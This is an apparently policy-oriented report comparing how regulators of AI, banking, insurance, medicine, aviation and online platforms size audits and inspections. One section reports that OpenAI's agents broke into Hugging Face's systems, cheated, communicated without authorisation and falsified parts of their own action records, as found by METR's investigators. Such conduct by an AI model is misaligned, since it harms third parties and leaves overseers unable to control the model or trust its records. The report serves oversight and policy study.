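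The penalty for failing to have an audit is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to fall under the audit rule, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated that a thorough audit at their second assurance level would cost at least $1 million. Bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent than the fine. Under the AI Act, by comparison, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for refusing access.

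### Approving the auditors

Illinois has left the quality of auditors largely to general professional standards, while bills in California have proposed more direct control. The 2025 text of Assembly Bill 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report misconduct. This could help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but enrolment alone wouldn't give an auditor access to anything.

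Under a 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813, the attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give developers a reason to open their systems to inspection voluntarily, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The scheme would therefore depend on the attorney general's willingness to withdraw approval from lenient certifiers.

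The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so they are supposed to choose their auditors before knowing one of the main standards those auditors might apply.

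These commitments are voluntary, but federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a voluntary promise to hire an auditor would probably not be enough.

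### Who decides what is necessary

| | EU evaluation | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The Commission | The developer |
| When it happens | When the Commission decides, if the conditions in Article 92 apply | Every year from 2028 |
| What the examiner assesses | Compliance with the AI Act, or systemic risk | Compliance with the Act's framework and transparency duties |
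| Who sets the working conditions | The Commission | The developer, for security reasons |
| Who settles a dispute over access | The EU courts | The Act provides no procedure |

In American discovery, a judge has the final say when the party that wants evidence and the party that has it disagree. The Commission, by contrast, judges its own need for access, and the company must comply unless it persuades a court to intervene. This could lead to excessive demands, especially since the courts give the Commission so much discretion. So far, however, the Commission has shown more caution than overreach.

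In Illinois, the developer has the practical advantage because it already holds the material. An auditor who disagrees with the developer about access can refuse to certify the results, or can describe the limits of the review in the report. The auditor can't sue under the Act because only the attorney general has that power. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary access isn't the audit the law requires, but would first have to learn that the developer had withheld something.

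The EU matches the depth of scrutiny to the possible harm more closely than Illinois does. It asks additional questions about models with systemic risk, and the AI Office can evaluate these models without first showing that written answers were inadequate. The office can choose anything from a short test through an API to employee-level access. Illinois requires the same kind of audit for every large frontier developer, even if one company's models are much more dangerous than another's.

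Christoph notes that the Commission's guidelines also promise more trust to companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, while others can expect more requests for information. This is a sensible way to save staff time if signing the code reliably indicates good practice, but OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and their models were the ones that broke into other organisations during testing.

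The two designs could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A yearly audit could reveal which developer needs a closer look, and a regulator with powers like the Commission's could then inspect the model itself. For that to work, the auditor would have to report what it was unable to see. Illinois already requires a description of the information the auditor reviewed, and legislators could also require a list of every request the developer refused.

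## How regulators of banking, insurance, medicine, aviation and online platforms size their checks

The European Commission has only begun to use its powers over AI models, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. But supervisors of banks, medicines and aircraft have spent decades deciding how closely to check models and software that companies understand much better than the supervisors do. American insurance regulators and the EU's platform supervisors have newer methods. All of these regulators decide how deeply to check based on something they can find out early, such as how much money depends on a model, how badly a fault could hurt someone or how many people use a service.

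### How much money depends on a bank's model

Banks use models to set loan terms, estimate losses and detect money laundering. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on these models, usually called SR 11-7. It asked banks to review each model at least once a year and to have it validated by people independent of its developers, with more rigour for more important models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third federal bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied heavily on the guidance.

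The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation depends largely on a model's materiality, which has two parts. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and the bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does neither.

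The guidance has no numbered levels. A bank that considers a model immaterial may only have to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. A highly material model calls for "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight". The bank also considers inherent risk, which rises with a model's complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and weaknesses in its data.

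Validation includes checking the model's design and comparing its predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans, or 200, will default within a year, and 260 do. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would typically move the total by about √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so an excess of 60 would be strong evidence of a fault in the model. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the bank would also have to check whether the economy explained the excess.

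The bank does this work itself, and its supervisor mainly reads the bank's list of models, validation reports and monitoring records. If a report looks doubtful, the examiner can ask for more, because federal law lets national bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs. Models from outside suppliers are harder to check because a supplier may not give the bank its code, data or methodology. The agencies accept this, but still expect the bank to understand the model's design and development data and to monitor its results. Under the Bank Service Company Act, the agencies can also examine some suppliers directly.

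The guidance's main weakness is that it defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A lending model that unfairly rejects older applicants could do serious harm without threatening the bank, especially if the portfolio is small. Fair-lending laws still apply to the model, but its materiality rating gives the bank little reason to examine it closely. The EU, by contrast, classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk whatever the size of the lender's portfolio.

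The 2026 guidance is also narrower and less strict than its predecessor. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank has to choose its own controls for them. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI by themselves. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use such systems. For now, a bank has more federal guidance on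 validating a conventional loss model than on an AI agent that can move money, though caution about writing detailed rules too early is understandable.

### Questions that deepen with an insurer's use of AI

State governments regulate most insurance in the United States, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC has been developing questionnaires, originally called the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool", that state regulators can use to examine insurers' AI. The title of Hilton (2025), *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, suggests that companies had doubts from the start. The NAIC later renamed the tool the "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement". According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, the new name was meant to reduce confusion, because the document is not a certification,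 a rating or a new law.

The NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) contains the fifth draft, from August, which has four exhibits. A regulator can stop after the first exhibit if the insurer uses AI little or only for low-risk work.

| Exhibit | What the regulator asks for | When the regulator might use it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each area of business, their uses, and a model inventory with the insurer's risk ratings | At the start |
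| B | The insurer's programme for governing AI, including testing, suppliers and the role of the board | If the answers to A suggest a significant risk |
| C | Details of each high-risk model, including its limits, its last test and any regulatory action over it | For models that could harm consumers or the insurer's finances |
| D | The sources and uses of up to 25 types of data, such as age, medical records, social media and voice analysis | When the data themselves may create a risk |

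In Exhibit A, the insurer separately counts models with a direct impact on consumers and models with a material financial impact. For each group, it distinguishes generative and agentic models, other machine-learning models and generalised linear models (GLMs), a much older technique that insurers often use for pricing. A common kind of GLM multiplies a base rate by a series of factors. If the base rate is 0.08 claims a year, and the factors for a young driver and a city address are 1.5 and 1.2, the expected rate is 0.08 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.144 claims a year. An examiner can question each factor, which is much harder with a neural network. But the NAIC warns that GLMs can discriminate unfairly too, for example if an address factor disadvantages a racial group.

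The pilot began in March 2026 with 12 states, including California, Florida, Vermont and Wisconsin. According to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), the states used the questionnaires in market conduct examinations, which look at how insurers treat customers, and in financial examinations, financial analyses and more general inquiries. They met almost weekly to compare experiences. Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, said the states could add or change questions to suit their needs.

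After the first feedback from companies and states, the NAIC clarified several definitions, made the request for a model inventory explicit, and told regulators more plainly that they could narrow their requests. The pilot was due to run through September. The NAIC planned to seek public comment on the fifth draft and then a sixth, and to consider adopting a final version at its autumn meeting. The feedback covers how states and companies found the process, but the NAIC has not published evidence on whether the questionnaires uncover faults that an ordinary examination would miss.

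The exhibits rely heavily on the insurer's own judgement. The insurer sets the criteria for calling a model high-risk, and the regulator may accept the insurer's threshold for a material financial impact if the insurer explains it. The draft defines inherent risk as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting, although Exhibit C also covers harm to consumers. An insurer that followed the definition literally could give a low risk rating to a model that wrongly denied many small claims.

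A system that gives staff information without suggesting a decision counts as "support". The draft's definition of direct consumer impact covers only systems that automate a decision or advise the person making it, so a program that summarises medical records for a claims adjuster might fall outside it, even if the summary omitted the fact that would have won the claim. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers, told the working group that anyone reviewing such summaries needs enough information, time and authority to question them.

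Imsirovic suggested adjusting oversight to five features of a system: the importance of the decision, the system's autonomy, whether the insurer can explain the system's results, how quickly the system can change, and how much the insurer depends on an outside supplier. This list comes closer to addressing unequal information than the NAIC's two impact columns, because an insurer that can't explain or test its supplier's model would face more scrutiny. He also cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks, without being retrained, when they could use ten times as many tokens. An insurer could therefore significantly change a model's risk without changing the model the regulator had reviewed.

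### Severity and influence in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns medical devices to three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, can go on sale without an FDA review. Makers of class II devices usually have to show that theirs is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A class III device, such as an implanted pacemaker, normally needs studies of the device itself showing that it is safe and effective. Software can fall into any of these classes, and most AI devices that the FDA has authorised are class II.

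A device's class determines the type of review, but a separate scale determines how much software documentation the company submits. The FDA's current guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), replaced guidance from 2005. As Innolitics' *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023) explains, it reduced three "levels of concern" to two levels of documentation, basic and enhanced. A device needs enhanced documentation if a software fault could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. The company assesses that risk before taking any safety measures into account, so it can't avoid closer review by citing a safeguard that the FDA hasn't yet checked.

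At both levels, the FDA receives a description of the software, its requirements and architecture, the risk analysis, the results of testing the complete system and a list of known faults. Enhanced documentation adds the detailed design and the tests of individual parts and of how they work together. Neither level normally includes source code. According to FDA slides, one aim of the guidance is to promote "Least Burdensome Principles", so the agency is trying to limit its requests to what it needs, much as a judge compares burden with benefit under Rule 26.

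Severity is a sensible measure for a pacemaker, where one fault can kill. It is less suitable for a program that repeats a small mistake across millions of scans, because neither the class nor the documentation level depends directly on the number of patients. Comparison with an existing device also has a drawback for AI, because two programs may detect the same disease on a scan but fail on different patients if they learned from different data.

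In January 2025, the FDA published more specific draft guidance for AI devices, including what to submit about a model's data and performance. An FDA agenda lists the final version on its lower-priority "B-List". Separate guidance, finalized in December 2024, lets a manufacturer describe future changes to an AI device in advance and make them without a new application for each one. The reviewer then examines the method for controlling the changes as well as the current version of the device.

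A different scheme covers AI that produces evidence about a drug. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role and scope, called its context of use.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to show that its results are credible.
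5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its intended role.

The third step combines the model's influence (how much the decision relies on it compared with other evidence) with the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants AI to identify trial participants who can safely go home after taking it. If the AI alone decides, its influence is high, and because a mistake could be fatal, the consequence and overall risk are high too. In another example, AI checks how much medicine is in each vial. A wrong amount could be dangerous, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the AI has less influence and the risk is lower.

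The FDA expects more evidence and detail as this risk rises. If a model proves inadequate at the last step, the company can improve it, test it more rigorously or reduce its influence by adding other evidence. Adding other evidence helps when the model's supplier refuses to disclose its training data, because a laboratory measurement may answer the question without anyone inspecting the model.

Influence closely resembles the fifth American discovery factor, the importance of the evidence in resolving the issues. It can be hard to establish. UnitedHealth and the patients in *Lokken* disagree about it, since the company denies that nH Predict made its coverage decisions. A drug company could likewise describe an AI result as one input among several even if its staff almost always follow it. Records of how often staff overrule the AI would be better evidence of its influence than a description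 of the intended process.

The drug scheme was still a non-binding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). The scheme does not cover AI that companies use to discover drugs or to streamline their internal work, as long as that use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

### Five levels for aircraft software

Aviation authorities size their checks by the worst effect that a software failure could have on an aircraft and the people in it. The manufacturer analyses the possible failures, and each piece of software gets a level based on the most serious failure it could contribute to. DO-178C, a 2011 standard that American and European authorities both accept, then sets the number of objectives the developer has to meet for that level.

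| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
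| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or a small inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but at level A someone other than the author has to verify far more of the work. The tests also become stricter, starting at level C, where they must run every statement in the code. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both ways. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. For the decision "X and (Y or Z)", four well-chosen tests can show this, although there are eight combinations of true and false.

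This approach concentrates on how the developer built the software because nobody could run enough tests to prove that it was safe. A catastrophic failure of an airliner's system should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, that rate would produce 0.09 failures on average. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was no higher, a developer would need about

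−ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

without a single failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one test system. The authorities instead review the developer's plans, requirements, designs, code and test records, often at four points between the first plan and the finished software. They can also look at the source code as part of this ordinary review, whereas the EU AI Act makes it a last resort.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An automatic system called MCAS contributed to both by pushing the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from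 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The software met its requirements, so a longer list of coding objectives would probably not have prevented the crashes. The FAA needed to challenge the hazard assessment, because all the later checks depended on it.

Machine learning causes a different problem for the standard. Conventional software has requirements that a reviewer can trace to particular lines of code. A neural network's code may be mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so a handful of tests can run all of it. Those tests would show almost nothing about how the network responds to fog on a runway, because its behaviour depends on weights learned from data.

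The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing "learning assurance" to fill this gap. Developers would have to show that the data adequately cover the conditions in which the system will operate, that training followed a controlled process, and that the finished model performs well on new data. EASA's 2024 concept paper also classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, from those that assist a person, to those that work in a team with a person, to advanced automation. The requirements depend on the system's authority and on how severe a failure would be.

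In that paper, EASA expected to limit approvals of machine learning at the two highest software levels until it had more experience. In November 2025 it published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, which was open for comment until February 2026. The proposal is part of EASA's work to bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation law. EASA has gone further than the American bank regulators, who left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance. But developers still can't use EASA's work as a complete substitute for DO-178C.

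Another EASA rule deserves more attention from AI regulators. When EASA certifies an aircraft, it decides how much of the manufacturer's evidence its own staff will check based on how likely the company is to have missed a violation and how serious the effect would be. It checks more of it when the aircraft has novel features or is complex, or when the manufacturer has limited experience. A regulator using this approach for AI would look harder at a first-time developer than at one with a good record, even if their systems could do equal harm. The approach depends on how well the authority knows the company. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's long experience would have counted in its favour.

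### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on the online platforms and search engines with the most users. These duties apply once the Commission designates a service averaging at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission can adjust this threshold if the population changes enough. Platforms have to publish their user numbers every six months, so most of the evidence for designation comes from the companies themselves.

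A designated platform must assess each year whether its service creates systemic risks, such as spreading illegal content or harming elections, children or fundamental rights. It must then reduce the risks it finds. The assessment covers recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or products to show each user.

The platform also has to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor is entitled to see all relevant data, enter the platform's premises and have its questions answered. Its opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't entirely positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The platform later publishes the audit report and may remove confidential information from it.

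Under the Digital Services Act, as in Illinois, the examined company chooses its auditor, but the Act has stricter rules on independence. The auditor can't have sold related non-audit services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules reduce conflicts of interest, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk to elections or children is acceptable, so auditors often depend on benchmarks that the platform has proposed.

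Researchers provide a check that neither the platform nor its auditor controls. Since 29 October 2025, they have been able to apply for non-public data from designated platforms to study systemic risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides whether the researchers qualify and whether their request is necessary and proportionate. After receiving the request from the regulator, the platform has 15 days to ask for a change because it doesn't have the data or because disclosure would endanger security or confidential information. If it asks for a change, it must suggest another way to meet the researchers' needs.

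The Act also lets qualifying researchers study a platform's publicly visible data without applying to a regulator. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. Regulators can go further and require a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them, and the Commission can order access to the platform's databases and algorithms.

User numbers are easier to compare than estimates of harm, but companies and regulators can still disagree about whom to count. The online retailer Zalando, which sells its own goods as well as those of other companies, challenged its designation by arguing that only visitors who saw other companies' offers should count. It estimated their number at about 30 million, while the Commission counted more than 83 million. In September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando couldn't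 show which of the 83 million had not seen such offers. The court held the lack of data against the company best able to collect it, much as the American committee intended when it added relative access to Rule 26.

Sizing checks by reach can also miss small services that do serious harm. A forum with two million users that encourages teenagers to harm themselves would be exempt from the yearly audits, while a large online shop must pay for them. The forum still has basic duties under the Act, but no auditor or vetted researcher has a right to its internal data. A bank supervisor could similarly miss a harmful model if little money depended on it.

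### What a standing supervisor already knows

None of these methods makes the first check deeper simply because the company holds most of the information. EASA's rule on its own involvement comes closest, because it requires the agency to consider how likely the company is to have missed a problem. But a manufacturer with an excellent record may still control nearly all the evidence.

The omission matters less when a regulator has a continuing relationship with the company. Teams of examiners follow the largest American banks throughout the year and can compare a new validation report with earlier ones and with the bank's actual losses. Insurance regulators receive regular financial statements and consumer complaints. Under the NAIC draft, they can also reuse answers an insurer has already given another state.

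Licensing has a similar effect. A company must provide enough evidence to get permission to sell an aircraft or a high-risk medical device, so delay usually hurts the company more than the regulator. After approval, manufacturers must report certain failures and injuries, which can reveal a fault that the original review missed. The FDA also inspects device manufacturers. Its old quality rules shielded internal audit reports from routine inspections, but the rules that took effect in February 2026 let inspectors review them. The new rules don't override legal privilege, which allowed Workday to keep its bias tests from Mobley.

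A one-off auditor has none of this history, so it can't tell whether this year's explanation contradicts last year's. It also usually can't hold up a product until the company answers. If an AI law copied a bank regulator's materiality test or the FDA's documentation levels without the reporting duties and inspections around them, its examiners would have much less protection against a misleading first answer. Keeping the same auditor for several years would help, at some risk to its independence.

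Regulators can miss important information even when they are in continuing contact with a company. The FAA had worked with Boeing for decades and still lacked important information about MCAS. Regular reports cover what the supervisor has thought to ask about, and most come from the company. They are more useful when the supervisor can compare them with evidence the company doesn't control, such as accident investigations, patients' complaints or researchers' analysis of platform data.

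The table compares what determines the depth of the initial check. Regulators may consider the missing factors later, when they decide whether to ask for more.

| Method | What sets the depth | What it mainly measures | Discovery factors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank model guidance | Exposure and purpose, adjusted for the model's inherent risk and the bank's size | Importance to the bank and financial consequence | Relative access; importance to people outside the bank |
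| NAIC questionnaires (draft) | Consumer and financial impact, and the insurer's own risk ratings | Importance and consequence | Relative access; resources |
| FDA device classes and documentation levels | Risk from the device and the severity of a software fault | Consequence | Relative access; resources; the total amount at stake |
| FDA scheme for AI in drug decisions (draft) | The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision | Importance of the model's evidence, and consequence | Relative access; resources |
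| Aviation software levels | The worst effect of a failure | Consequence | Relative access; resources; burden compared with benefit |
| Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | Reach | Relative access; importance of the issues; importance of particular evidence |

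## Trade secrets, refusal and limits set by the examined company

A bank supervisor who gets an evasive answer can ask again next quarter, but an outsider who wants to investigate an AI company after an accident often needs the company's permission. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Goyal and colleagues note that the law requires reports only for a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. OpenAI let outside researchers in voluntarily and could therefore set the terms.

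### Six days at OpenAI's offices

Two of the three researchers worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and the third came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), answers seven questions agreed on with OpenAI, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour.

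The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers some of this. It reports that cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI also acknowledges that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know their significance. OpenAI says that outside advisers helped validate its understanding, but METR did not check these claims.

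METR had earlier described what a thorough inquiry would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's researchers got only part of this at OpenAI.

| What METR wanted for a thorough inquiry | What its researchers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that made up the rest |
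| Complete records of the agents' actions | By the third visit, about 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the agents' main message channel |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it also prevented METR from checking whether the model would behave the same way again.

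The transcripts record each agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 80 of them and then about 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also supplied the messages agents had sent through their main channel, without selecting them for relevance. METR drew 100 of those messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to the transcripts it had received.

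Fifteen messages are too few for a reliable estimate, so OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 and traced 25% of them, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. After allowing for messages that the search should have matched but didn't, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. By then, METR's team had spent four days on site and submitted two versions of its report.

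OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that used the channel. Of another 100 random messages, 99 came from agents in the enlarged set. METR concluded that these agents accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support that, since with one miss in 100 the true share could be as low as 94.6% at 95% confidence, but coverage had clearly improved. The better coverage also changed the findings, as METR learned only on this third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

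Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead anyone. Searching for signs of intrusion is an obvious way to start, and OpenAI itself ran the larger test that showed how much was missing. But its first selection still left out about 70% of the relevant activity, and METR could measure the gap only because it had an unfiltered list to compare with.

The researchers also depended on OpenAI for their tools. The transcripts were too long to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them, using roughly $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR could not have finished in six days without this help. But copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis misrepresented some of the evidence.

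OpenAI had the right to redact METR's report. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. The researchers also acknowledged that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced some of their decisions on drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

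A reader commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making such inquiries compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents. The board also relies on manufacturers' engineers for technical help, but it can subpoena evidence and decides what goes in its report.

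### Secrecy as part of the burden

Trade secrets have no absolute protection in American discovery. Under Rule 26(c), a judge can forbid the disclosure of a secret or allow it "only in a specified way". The risk of a leak therefore counts towards the burden of producing evidence, along with the cost of engineers and lawyers. In simplified form,

expected burden = cost of the work + (probability of a leak × loss from a leak).

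Suppose a leak of a model's weights would cost its developer $1 billion, and sending a copy to an examiner's office has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. The expected loss is $1 million. If the examiner works on an isolated computer instead and the chance falls to 1 in 50,000, the expected loss is $20,000. An examination worth $500,000 would then be justified if the work cost less than $480,000. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a company shouldn't be able to block a request for restricted access by citing the risk of sending out a copy.

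Restrictions can reduce the benefit of an examination as well as its burden, as the Illinois limits on copying and note-taking might.

### Inspection rooms, clearance and secure hardware

American courts have used inspection rooms for source code for many years. Under a model order from the federal court in northern California for patent and trade secret cases, the company puts its code on a secured computer with no internet connection, usually at its lawyers' office. The other side's approved experts can search the code but not copy it. The company may watch them, but only to prevent copying. It must also supply paper copies of limited portions that the experts reasonably need for the case. If the company objects to an expert, the two sides can take the dispute to a judge.

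The parties in AI copyright cases have adapted this method for training data. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let authors' representatives inspect its training data on an offline computer at its San Francisco office. In the newspapers' lawsuit, the newspapers' experts searched the data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. That November, OpenAI's engineers erased the experts' results from one machine and could not fully restore the file names and folder structure. The newspapers said they had no reason to think this was intentional, but their experts had lost a week's work. OpenAI blamed a change the newspapers had requested. Whoever was at fault, an examiner working on the company's machines needs a separate, secure place to store results.

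Protective orders also divide material into tiers. The parties themselves may read ordinary confidential documents, while only outside lawyers and approved experts see the most sensitive ones. An AI auditor could organise a team similarly. Everyone would read the safety policies and test summaries, but only two or three vetted people would examine the weights or training methods. They would share only what their colleagues needed for the conclusions. Restricting access this way would reduce the risk of a leak but leave fewer people to catch mistakes. If the company had an unrestricted veto over who joined the inner group, it could also exclude the most capable examiners.

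Several of the largest developers have already taken part in on-site and confidential review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further in October, announcing that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Working on site can make it harder to check details later. According to a footnote in the Hugging Face report, METR couldn't confirm which agent had assigned a particular task because the researchers had left OpenAI's offices by the time they added that detail.

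Secure hardware could protect both sides' secrets at once. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer chip that is meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner. An examination could work as follows:

1. The company encrypts its model, and the examiner encrypts the test questions.
2. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the program it is running.
3. Both sides check the statement and release their keys to the chip.
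4. The chip runs the test and reveals only the agreed results.

The examiner never receives the weights, and the company can't read the questions and prepare the model for them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of such a system, which ran typical audit benchmarks on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1. This is good evidence that the method works for a fixed list of questions. Investigating a frontier model spread across many chips would be much harder, especially if each question depended on the previous answer.

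The hardware can also be attacked. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from such chips using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, and whoever hosts the test, whether the examined company or the examiner, has that access. A data centre that neither side controls would be safer, but both would have to trust whoever runs it.

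### Public conclusions from private evidence

When only a few examiners can see the evidence, everyone else has to trust their judgement. Two of METR's assessments of Anthropic show how deeper access can reduce the amount of evidence that is published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

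METR's evaluators saw much more for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot judge it for themselves. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

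A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, which Anthropic says could accelerate other AI developers. METR's conclusions were important enough to check. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate and, with substantial uncertainty, attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. White accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

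Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the material. It is a weaker reason for refusing to let a few people working for the committee read it in confidence, although each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Commons committees can formally demand papers, but they have few practical ways to make a company comply.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying on opaque judgement. She was one of the Hugging Face investigators but wrote in a personal capacity. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. An accountant can sign a short opinion on a company's finances because other accountants know the standards behind it, but AI evaluators have no comparable standards, so their verdicts are hard to assess without seeing the evidence.

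### Refusal and lost evidence in American courts

If OpenAI had refused METR's requests, METR could have complained publicly or withdrawn. American judges have stronger remedies when a company disobeys a discovery order. Under Rule 37(b), the judge can treat disputed facts as proved, bar the company from using certain evidence or decide the case against it. The company normally also has to pay the costs its failure caused.

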